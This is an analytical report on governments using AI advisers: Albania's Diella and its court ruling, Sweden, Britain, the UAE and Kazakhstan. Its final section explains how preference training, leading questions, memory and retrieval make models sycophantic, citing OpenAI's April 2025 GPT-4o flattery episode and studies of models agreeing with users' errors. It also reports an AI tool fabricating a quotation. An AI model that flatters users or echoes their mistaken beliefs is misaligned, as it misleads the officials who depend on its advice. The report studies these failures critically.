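Even supporters of the project have asked for safeguards. Sultan AlRaeesi, an AI policy expert who takes part in a national training programme, told WAM that AI's growing role in policy needed clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. Experts in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* want such rules turned from policy documents into working controls. One such control for the Cabinet adviser would be a record of each recommendation, the decision ministers made, and the reasons for any difference between them. Without such a record, there is no good evidence that the system has changed a decision. The official announcements describe its functions and expected benefits but name no proposal that ministers amended or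 dropped on its advice.

### A prime minister's second opinion

Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and LeChat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. He said he used them for a "second opinion", asking what others had done and whether the government should "think the complete opposite".

This is the second role on the scale, private consultation outside official channels. It is also a fairly sensible way to use a chatbot, because someone who asks for the opposite view is at least trying to look beyond his own. A prime minister surrounded by loyal staff may find it easier to ask a machine for that view. But this prime minister did not say what he did with the answers or name a decision they affected. A politician can ask for the best case against a policy, find it weak and become more confident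 than before, which is reasonable if the case was weak but a mistake if the chatbot merely argued it badly.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it. She also argued that a chatbot could not offer a meaningful opinion on political ideas because it reflected the views of the people who built it. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them only to get a rough idea.

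The reply addresses secrecy better than influence. A rough idea at the start of a discussion can determine which options officials study, and they may never learn where the idea came from. Dignum's last point is harder to accept as it stands, because Swedes did not vote for Kristersson's human advisers either, and he remained answerable for whatever he decided. Her worry about overconfidence is stronger, although one interview is not enough to tell whether it applied to him.

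A few days later his deputy, Ebba Busch, had to apologise for using a quotation fabricated by an AI tool. In a major speech she had attributed words to the journalist Elina Pahnke that Pahnke had never said or written. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) identifies the tool as ChatGPT, but that summary is itself AI-generated, and the Swedish headlines collected with it mention only a search with an AI tool. According to those headlines, critics said Busch did not understand how AI works, and a columnist at the newspaper *Aftonbladet* demanded that her party, the Christian Democrats, publish the prompt.

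Seeing the prompt would help explain the error. If someone asked the tool for a quotation that illustrated a particular opinion, it may have supplied one to fit the request, and nobody may have checked with Pahnke because the quotation suited the speech. If someone asked a neutral question, the tool made an error without being steered towards an opinion. Help with a text is the smallest role on the scale, but this is the only Swedish case in which the software clearly had an effect: it changed what a deputy prime minister said in public, though no government decision is known to have depended on it.

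### Peter Kyle's chat records

The magazine *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain records of ChatGPT conversations held by Peter Kyle, then Britain's secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and published them in March 2025. The records are a rare example of a minister's questions to a chatbot being made public. Their release surprised some specialists, who had not expected the law to cover a minister's chats, and raised the question of what other governments should disclose.

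Much of what Kyle asked the chatbot was harmless. He asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. A minister who looks up "quantum" before a meeting with physicists is preparing properly, and the chatbot means he doesn't have to ask an official.

In a question closer to policy, Kyle asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. Its reasons included poor awareness, worries about regulation and a lack of government support. The last reason reflected poorly on Kyle, the cabinet minister in charge of AI. One answer proves little about how chatbots treat ministers, but it shows that they can raise an unwelcome point, at least when the question does not suggest which answer the minister would prefer.

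Kyle's department said the chatbot did not replace the advice he routinely received from officials. The records don't show whether this is true, because they contain his questions and the chatbot's answers but not what he did next. They are still better evidence than Kristersson's interview, since a reader can check the wording of the exchange. To trace an effect on policy, someone would have to compare the records with officials' submissions to Kyle and his decisions in the following weeks.

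### Software for British officials

British civil servants also have AI tools, which may affect ministers more than ministers' occasional private chats with AI do. In January 2025 the government announced a set of these tools called Humphrey, after the scheming official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Redbox summarises documents and helps prepare briefings. Parlex searches decades of parliamentary debate so that officials can see how members might react to a proposal. Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes.

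All three belong in the first role, as drafting or research tools. In 2025 the government tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses. It reported that the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials who read the responses. This comparison with human work is more useful than a claim about speed. It does not show that ministers made a different decision because of the tool, and they should not have if it worked as intended.

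Other trials measured time saved. In one, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. In a separate evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that time saved on individual tasks had made staff more productive. Neither trial was designed to measure the quality of advice to ministers.

Yet summaries deserve such a test more than any other part of this work. David Davis complained that ministers receive summaries of summaries, and Redbox can add another layer in seconds. Suppose it shortens a 60-page assessment to one page and drops a paragraph about a small group of people who would lose their homes. The minister may approve the policy without knowing the paragraph existed. No one would call the software an adviser, and the file would show only that an official had prepared a briefing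 as usual.

### A vote in Kazakhstan and a mirror in Romania

Kazakhstan went further than the UAE in one respect when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, made an AI system called SKAI a voting member of its board of directors in October 2025. The fund owns many of the country's largest companies. Reports at the time described SKAI as drawing on the fund's internal documents and the board's earlier decisions.

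SKAI does not fit neatly into any of the five roles. Like the UAE's system, it sits on a board, but it votes as well as advises. It cannot decide anything alone, and the board governs a state-owned fund, not a ministry. Its vote matters only when the human directors are closely divided. The best evidence of influence would be minutes that showed SKAI breaking a tie, or a director changing sides after hearing its analysis. The appointment itself is evidence only of the fund's enthusiasm. If the system learns from earlier board decisions, there is some reason to expect that it will vote as the board usually has.

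Romania's experiment is older and mostly over. In March 2023, Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă presented an "adviser" called ION, which predates the current generation of chatbots. It was a tall, mirror-like panel with a voice. Romanians could send it messages through a website or on social media, and the software was meant to sort them and report the nation's main concerns to the government. At the launch, ION told Ciucă that its role was to represent people "like a mirror".

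Such a tool can help a government if it reveals complaints that ministers have not heard. But people who post about politics online are not a fair sample of the public, and organised groups can flood a system that counts messages. Ciucă left office in June 2023, three months after the launch, and ION is not known to have changed any decision of his government.

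## Can software hold ministerial office, and should it?

In a judgment it published on 9 November 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court concluded that Diella is not a minister under Albanian law, although it left in force the presidential decrees that mention a "virtual minister". Constitutions differ, but a government would face similar problems wherever ministers have to take an oath, sign binding acts and answer to a parliament.

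### The decrees of September 2025

Software cannot meet Albania's legal requirements for ministers. Ministers must be mentally competent citizens over 18, according to the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) adds that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or agency.

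President Bajram Begaj avoided the difficulty by appointing only people. His decree no. 331 of 12 September 2025 made Rama prime minister, and its Article 2 gave him "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister (English wording from the Manila Bulletin, 2025). Decree no. 333, which appointed the cabinet three days later, repeated the clause. The president's office explained that Article 2 assigned the prime minister a "specific function" and that Rama himself met the constitution's requirements, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he did not go as far as calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported.

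The cabinet list on the Albanian Government's website names 16 ministers besides Rama and notes that the new ministers took the oath before Begaj. It mentions Diella only in Rama's entry, as one of his responsibilities. The title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence therefore seems to come from the prime minister's office, not the decrees.

Gazment Bardhi of the opposition Democratic Party said the appointment broke the constitution and that Rama's "buffoonery" could not become law, according to India TV. He and a lawyer, Marash Logu, then represented 39 of the party's MPs before the Constitutional Court. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they argued that Begaj had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. They also argued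 that the decrees violated the separation of powers and the rules for appointing ministers.

### The Constitutional Court's answer

The judges considered the case on the documents in May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Most of their reasoning was about procedure, as summarised in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court can review general rules in the abstract, but the two clauses concerned one man, the prime minister, and in the judges' view did not by themselves create new powers or bodies. The president might have encroached on another institution's powers, but a group of MPs could not raise that dispute unless a power of their own was at stake. The MPs had named the prime minister, the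 cabinet and parliament as the institutions affected, but none was likely to complain because Rama's party controlled all three.

The court gave the MPs a fuller answer on eligibility. It called the virtual minister a computer program with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently, so the rules on who may hold a post do not apply to it, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Diella isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* reports that the judges found no actual constitutional office-holder, whatever terms the decrees used.

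This reasoning is rather convenient for the government. The eligibility test doesn't apply to Diella because Diella is so far from meeting it, and a prime minister can apparently call anything a minister as long as the decree gives it no power. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the clauses as unconstitutional. Although the opposition lost the case, it won much of the argument, since the majority upheld the decrees only because it regarded Diella as a tool.

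The court also set limits for later systems. It called the case unprecedented and held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Radio Nacional adds that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, especially where the results may affect people's rights. They must supervise the system and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with the data. Responsibility stays with the official or body that holds the legal power. A firm that lost a tender because of Diella's assessment could presumably cite these passages in an ordinary court, where it could show a loss of its own.

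### What office demands of a person

In a speech that Rama's government recorded for parliament in September 2025, the avatar put forward a different theory of office. It said that the constitution refers to institutions at the people's service and does not mention chromosomes or flesh, Fortune (2025) reported. It also asked MPs to judge it by its function and not its origin. On this theory, anything that can do a minister's work can be a minister. But that work includes more than analysis and decisions, and several of a minister's duties make sense only for somebody who can be held to them.

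Albanian ministers take an oath, swearing on their honour to implement the constitution and the laws faithfully. A program could play a recording of those words, but it would not have promised anything, because a promise needs someone whom others can blame for breaking it. Once a minister has sworn the oath, that person can no longer say that the duty belonged to someone else, although for a bad minister the oath may be a mere ceremony.

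A signature serves a similar purpose for a single act. The portal behind Diella already puts electronic seals on certificates, so software can produce documents with legal effect, but that effect comes from the state body that holds the power to issue them. If Diella sealed a contract award that no official had the power to make, the seal would not make the award valid.

Ministers must also attend parliament and answer questions. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella the floor in September 2025, arguing that the decree made it part of his own responsibilities, and linked its speech to his own speaking time. Diella spoke by video and took no questions. A current language model could answer questions live, probably more fluently than many ministers. However, it could report only what its documents contained, and its undertakings would not bind a version that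 its developers installed later.

The difference is clearest in dismissal and prosecution, and Albania has a recent example. In November 2025 the special court for corruption suspended the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, on a charge of violating the equality of bidders in two public works tenders, according to Alfapress' *The “Balluku” case and the constitutional doubts about a decision without precedent*. Rama's government argued that the suspension left an "institutional vacuum" and interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the president and parliament. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 8, dated 06.02.2026* (2026) rejected Rama's application. The eight judges split four to four, which counts as a rejection under Albanian law, according to Euronews Albania. Balluku lost both her government posts but kept her seat in parliament, and no court had yet ruled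 on her guilt.

No court could do the same to Diella. An engineer can switch the system off, but that would punish nobody, and Rama would still hold every responsibility the decrees mention. The actor Anila Bisha wants the virtual minister suspended and €1 million in compensation, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), but she had to sue the people and bodies behind the software. Prosecutors who suspect crimes at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, have likewise accused the agency's managers.

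### Delegation to officials and to machines

Human ministers don't make most of their decisions in person either, so a defender of AI ministers might ask why the machine needs to be personally responsible. In *Carltona*, the classic English case on officials who use a minister's powers, Lord Greene held that a decision an official makes under the minister's authority is constitutionally the minister's own. Strictly, this is not delegation, because the law treats the official as acting in the minister's place, not as holding a separate power.

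Lord Greene justified the rule on the ground that ministers must answer to Parliament for what their officials do, and also for giving an important matter to somebody too junior. One could stretch this to software, since a minister could likewise answer for choosing a poor system. But Lord Greene was speaking of responsible officials, who can use judgment, notice that a case is unusual and refer it upwards. British social security law expressly allows computers to make certain decisions, which suggests that *Carltona* does not clearly cover machines, because the provision would otherwise have been unnecessary. However, Parliament may only have wanted certainty.

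The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can go wrong without such a law. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large sum in interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter, under the deputy commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and explained that an official had entered figures into a template and had not read the letter the computer produced.

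Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion that a person has reached by a mental process and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so the tax office had never decided to give up the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the law would have to keep up with governments that increasingly automate their decisions, and that requiring human thought could let officials disown letters on which people had reasonably relied.

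If a procurement system sends out a contract award and nobody has considered the bids, then on the majority's approach there may be no decision at all, even though the award carries the minister's name. The winning bidder would then have no contract to rely on, and the losing bidders could not challenge the award as a decision. Australian statutes on automated decisions usually prevent this by treating the system's output as the decision of a named official. The case was decided on its particular facts and does not bind courts elsewhere, but it is a strong argument for passing such a statute before any government lets software award contracts.

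### What European Union law requires

Albania hopes to join the EU and has promised to align its laws with the EU's. Ta Nea reports that Albania's data protection law already follows EU standards. The two EU rules that matter most for automated government cover tenders less than many people assume.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The rule can still apply when a human makes only a token check. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself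 be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, however, is of little help in most tenders, because the regulation protects human beings and most bidders for public contracts are companies. A self-employed architect could use the article if software alone rejected her bid, and so perhaps could an expert whose CV the system scored as part of a company's offer.

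Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking), override a result and stop the system. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

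The Act's annex of high-risk systems covers, among other things, those that decide who qualifies for essential public benefits and those that help judges apply the law. It does not list the evaluation of public tenders or advice to ministers. DW therefore overstated the law when it wrote that the Act classes systems such as Diella as high-risk and that a human must sign off every algorithm that influences public administration in the EU. A member state could use AI to score bids without Article 14's human oversight requirement applying, unless the system also did something on the list. EU procurement law would still oblige the authority to tell losing bidders why they lost, which is probably the more useful protection for a company.

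### The case for an AI minister

The best argument for an AI minister is that software lacks motives that can corrupt a human minister. It has no relatives who bid for contracts, needs no campaign money and cannot be intimidated. In a country as small as Albania, removing those pressures from even one stage of a tender would be a real gain. Tenders could also become faster, with uniform criteria and a full record of every step.

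McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes how Albania hoped to use Diella, its AI minister, to prevent corruption in public procurement. Diella would help draft the terms of reference, specify who is eligible to bid, set price limits and check that documents are complete and valid. At each of these four points, a human procurement expert would review its recommendations before they became official, and an audit trail would let others trace how officials reached a decision. The firm concludes that "in theory" combining objectivity with transparency would rule out corruption.

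The expert's review makes the plan safer because the expert can correct the system's mistakes, but an expert with the power to change recommendations could also be bribed. The plan could still reduce corruption, because an expert who overrules a sensible recommendation leaves a record that a prosecutor might find. This is a reasonable hope, though much more modest than Rama's original promise.

A system without private interests still has owners and instructions. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, Rama said half in jest that Diella was "my daughter" and "very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). A losing bidder would have reason to distrust an evaluator loyal to the head of government. Someone who once had to bribe several committee members might now need to bribe only the engineer who writes the instructions.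 But a few engineers are easier to watch than hundreds of evaluators, provided their overseers do not work for the same agency.

The claim that software applies criteria uniformly also needs qualifying. A tired panel may mark the last bid more harshly than the first, and software should do better. But a language model's output is partly random, so it may give the same bid 78 points today and 84 tomorrow. A procurement office would have to measure this variation before calling the scores uniform. A consistent system also repeats its errors. If it undervalues bids that small firms write in plain language, it will do so in every tender, whereas the members of a human panel at least have different prejudices. However, testers can find a consistent error by running old bids through the system, which they can't do with a panel whose members have retired.

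The full record is the most promising of these advantages, though a log shows a system's inputs and outputs, not necessarily the reasons for them. A model's written explanation of its score may sound convincing without describing how the score arose. Quick evaluation gives bidders less time to lobby and officials less opportunity to demand money for moving a file along. But people need time to deal with complaints, and a government that saved three weeks on evaluation and then shortened the appeal period would lose part of the benefit.

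A procurement agency could get all these advantages, including the scoring, the log and the speed, from software that isn't called a minister. Supporters might answer that a seat in government gives the project political weight and shows hesitant officials that the prime minister is serious. This may be true, but that weight would also make it harder for a junior official to report that the system had scored a bid wrongly.

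### Who answers for the system

Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert whom DW interviewed, argues on constitutional grounds against software holding ministerial office. He says the word "minister" is inseparable from a physical person with the responsibilities of the post, and that no algorithm can be accountable to citizens. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, raised a more practical objection in October 2025, that the public did not know what data Diella relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it.

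Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, fears for democracy if governments place technical rationality above political accountability. Part of this worry concerns consent. Albanians voted in May 2025, and Rama first raised the idea of an AI minister in public that summer, so they could not approve or reject it at the election. The lack of a vote on Diella is a weak objection by itself, because voters seldom choose individual ministers and many countries appoint experts who have never stood for election. Consent matters more after the appointment, when voters and their representatives need to be able to remove whoever made a bad decision.

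One reply is that a named human can answer for the system. The Albanian court took this view, which resembles the *Carltona* principle. It is a good reply, but it works in practice only if that person has the power to change or stop the system, knows enough about it to explain a result, and stands to lose something if it fails. A minister who can say only that the computer produced the score takes the blame for the result without being able to explain it.

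Rama is a poor choice to answer for Diella. He has the power to stop it, but he already answers for the entire government, and MPs are unlikely to remove him over the scoring of a contract for school furniture. The head of the procurement agency or a procurement minister would be better placed to answer for the system, because parliament could question that person in detail, and they could be dismissed to show that a failure matters without bringing down the government.

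If a human holds the power, signs the award, faces the questions and can lose the job, that person holds the office, and there is little basis for calling the software a minister. The software may be a good adviser to that person or, if a statute allows it, decide a narrow class of cases under delegation. If no human does these things, the software comes closer to being a minister in fact, but the accountability objections then apply in full.

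Changing the law to give an AI system legal personality would make it a possible defendant, but it would not give anyone a reason to fear the verdict. Legislators could do this in theory, since they have long given companies rights and duties as legal persons, although in Albania the Socialists hold 83 seats and need 93 to amend the constitution. But a company has assets that a court can seize, owners who lose money and directors who can go to prison. Software with a government budget would pay its fines out of public funds.

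Governments should not give software ministerial office, even where it does the work well, because the title adds no legal power and makes it less clear whom to blame. That helps a government that wants to blame the software for a decision. Software can still influence decisions without the title. A human minister could sign every recommendation within a minute of receiving it and still meet the formal requirements of an oath, a signature and a named person who answers to parliament.

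## How could a model's advice come to repeat what a minister already thinks?

A minister who accepts every recommendation from an AI adviser may still be following her own opinions if the recommendations only restate them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because preference training may make the model too agreeable or the minister may ask leading questions. The system may also store her earlier remarks or rely mainly on her own ministry's papers. If several ministries consult the same model, one mistaken answer can look like agreement across the government.

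### Training that rewards agreement

In the standard method of fitting a model to human preferences, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut, the model writes two answers to a question and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to build a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores to the raters' choices with this rule:

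P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t), which turns any number t into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer wins more often as its lead in score grows.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, but penalise it for moving far from the original model, because the scores are reliable only for answers like those the raters saw. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be:

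trained model's probability of an answer ∝ original model's probability × exp(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the more the scores matter.

Suppose a housing minister tells the model that she favours a rent cap, and the model can either agree or object. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives an exponent of 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 58. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model agrees about 58 times for every time it objects, even though the raters only mildly preferred agreement.

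This idealised calculation assumes unlimited ratings, perfect training and just two possible answers, which differ only in whether they agree or object. The result also depends heavily on its inputs. With β = 1, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1, the same as among the raters. If the original model had objected 999 times in 1,000 because it had strong grounds to, the trained model would agree only about 5 per cent of the time, even with β = 0.1. Such training therefore does the most damage where the model was unsure to begin with, as it may well be about the effects of a new policy.

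*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a reward model does not always favour agreement, even when a majority of raters do. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, but in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous, they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the reward model can still score objections higher on average, because a nearly unanimous rejection moves the scores much more than a mild preference does.

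Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that accepted the error and 64 that corrected it. The accepting replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, and the correcting replies did on the rest. When a program then chose the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement with the user's error became more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second. A minister would have no way of knowing which group her question belonged to.

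The 60 per cent in the rent-cap example is close to some real data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters preferred it 59 per cent of the time in two collections and 52 per cent in the third. That small difference has a large effect on the idealised model, which at 52 per cent would agree less than three times for every objection, compared with 58 times at the example's 60 per cent.

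The same study weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. The preference also varied with how the ratings were collected. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena clearly favoured the more agreeable answers, while paid annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable ones. Even sound ratings may teach a model to agree in general, because agreement will usually be rewarded if most users in the data are right.

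Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters are most likely to reward agreement when they wrote the question themselves, because they share any mistaken beliefs it contains. This is a conjecture, but it should worry any government that plans to improve its adviser with ratings from the minister's private office, whose opinions the model ought to question.

Replacing human raters with other models does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions emphasised qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with judges that played these qualities down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, so an ordinary choice of values would probably have a smaller one.

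### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model many people then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

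In its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode fits the theory that preference training encourages sycophancy but doesn't prove it.

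The company's tests had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. A ministry that judged its AI adviser by user satisfaction would have made the same mistake. OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A minister who consulted ChatGPT on the Wednesday and again on the Saturday could have used two noticeably different versions of the model without knowing it.

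OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block them. Models do not seem to have become more sycophantic since. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend. But their main model, which was typical of the market, was still 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

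Recent models are much better at resisting plain factual errors. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on science and medical questions after a conversation in which the user had expressed a related misconception. The model replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one in only about 1 per cent of cases. Both studies predate the newest models, but they suggest that a minister should worry less about false statements than about a one-sided selection of true ones.

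### Questions that contain their answers

The minister can steer a model by how she words her question, even if its training does not push it toward her view. She might ask neutrally, "What would a rent cap do?" If she instead asks "Why would a rent cap help tenants?", a list of benefits is a correct answer, because she asked only for benefits. If she writes "I am inclined to go ahead with the cap. Do you see any problems?", she asks for problems but also reveals which answer she would welcome, and a model that tends to agree may respond with two small problems and some encouragement.

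Ministers can have good reasons to ask a model for only the benefits of a policy, for example when they prepare for a debate, and a one-sided answer to that request isn't sycophancy. It becomes a problem if someone later copies the list into a briefing under the heading "Assessment". A private secretary who types the question for a minister may also build the minister's views into the wording without noticing.

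Follow-up questions can have a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In the other, the user challenged the model's first answer by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The reward models were slightly more likely to favour agreement when the user challenged the answer. Busy ministers who dislike an answer will probably ask a similar question, and if the model changes its answer, they may think the first one was careless.

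A model may agree with a minister because the minister is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They could do this because they had labelled each claim in their test beforehand as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. Nobody can label a new housing policy this way until it has run for some years, so it will rarely be possible to tell from a single answer whether the model has flattered the minister. Users may not notice flattery either. In a small experiment with 24 novices, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) found that 71 per cent saw no difference between a chatbot designed to agree with their mistakes and one that corrected them.

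### Memory of earlier conversations

A language model doesn't retain past conversations by itself, so many products add a memory system that stores short notes from each conversation and places the relevant ones before the user's next question. Suppose the minister remarks in January that landlords exaggerate their costs. In June she asks, in neutral terms, whether a rent cap would lead to fewer repairs. The model receives her question together with a note that she believes landlords exaggerate their costs, which makes the question a leading one.

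Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer measured this effect with simulated conversations in which the user held a mistaken belief. They then asked the model a related question and counted how often it gave the user's wrong answer after having answered correctly without any context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 5.7 per cent of cases when it received the full earlier conversation, and in 41.2 per cent when it instead received notes from a memory system called Mem0. With two rival memory systems, the figures were 34.3 and 18.1 per cent. On science and medical questions, the figure stayed below 4 per cent with all three memory systems.

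The full conversation did less harm than the notes because it included the assistant's replies. The memory systems tended to record what the user believed and leave out the correction. With Mem0, the results were almost the same overall whether the simulated assistant had supported or criticised the user's moral mistake, but the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the user admitted the mistake. So if a minister changes her mind after reading an answer but closes the window without saying so, the model may repeat her old opinion in the next conversation.

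The same notes can also improve advice. When they recorded a correct belief, they turned between 72 and 87 per cent of the model's wrong answers to moral questions into right ones. Memory gives the user's opinion more weight whether it is good or bad. That is acceptable for a personal preference, such as taste in restaurants, but not for a minister's theory of the housing market.

These figures may not apply to government. The conversations were artificial, and the moral questions had answers that most people accept, whereas reasonable people disagree about rent caps. Other studies have found smaller effects. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that memory profiles did not increase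 such agreement in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building profiles. Much seems to depend on what a memory system stores, and a government that buys one can at least ask to see those records.

A ministry can't avoid the problem just by sharing an account among its staff. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models also became more agreeable after an earlier conversation with somebody else, if that conversation revealed the other person's character and views. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

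### Retrieval from the government's own papers

Retrieval can return the minister's opinion to her even if the model has no tendency to flatter. The system divides its documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the question in the same way and passes on only the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, so the minister doesn't see the rest.

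*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this search to the court of Tang China, where the eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which reports he saw first. A report of famine that reached him after he had approved a military campaign had no influence on that decision. Niu argues that retrieval systems likewise favour documents that resemble the question and so reinforce the assumptions behind it.

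Niu does not measure how often this happens, and probably overstates the importance of resemblance. A paper on how rent caps harm tenants also resembles a question about how they help tenants, since both use much the same words. The choice of documents to search is probably the greater danger. Once a minister has announced a policy, her officials write mostly about how to carry it out. Suppose the ministry's collection holds 200 passages on the rent cap, of which 190 take the policy for granted and 10 contain criticism of it. A search that picked five passages at random would have a 77 per cent chance of missing all the critical ones.

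The resulting answer would cite five official sources, and every citation could be accurate. Officials who prepare papers also leave things out, but a minister can call them in and ask what they omitted. A government can also design the bias into the system, as the UAE may have done by having its Cabinet AI Advisor consult earlier Cabinet decisions.

### How much a "yes" is worth

The effect on the minister depends partly on how she interprets the answer. Suppose she is 60 per cent sure that a policy works, and an honest adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. Of 100 such policies, 60 would work and 40 would not. The adviser would say "yes" to 48 of the policies that work and to 8 of those that don't. A "yes" would be right 48 times out of 56, so it should raise her belief to about 86 per cent.

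A sycophantic adviser agrees with the minister half the time regardless of the facts and is otherwise honest. Out of 100 policies, it automatically says "yes" to 30 that work and 20 that don't. It judges the other 50 honestly and says "yes" to 24 that work and 4 that don't. In total, it says "yes" to 78 policies, of which 54 work, so a policy it approves has only a 69 per cent chance of working. If the minister thinks the adviser is always honest, she will be 86 per cent sure that the policy works.

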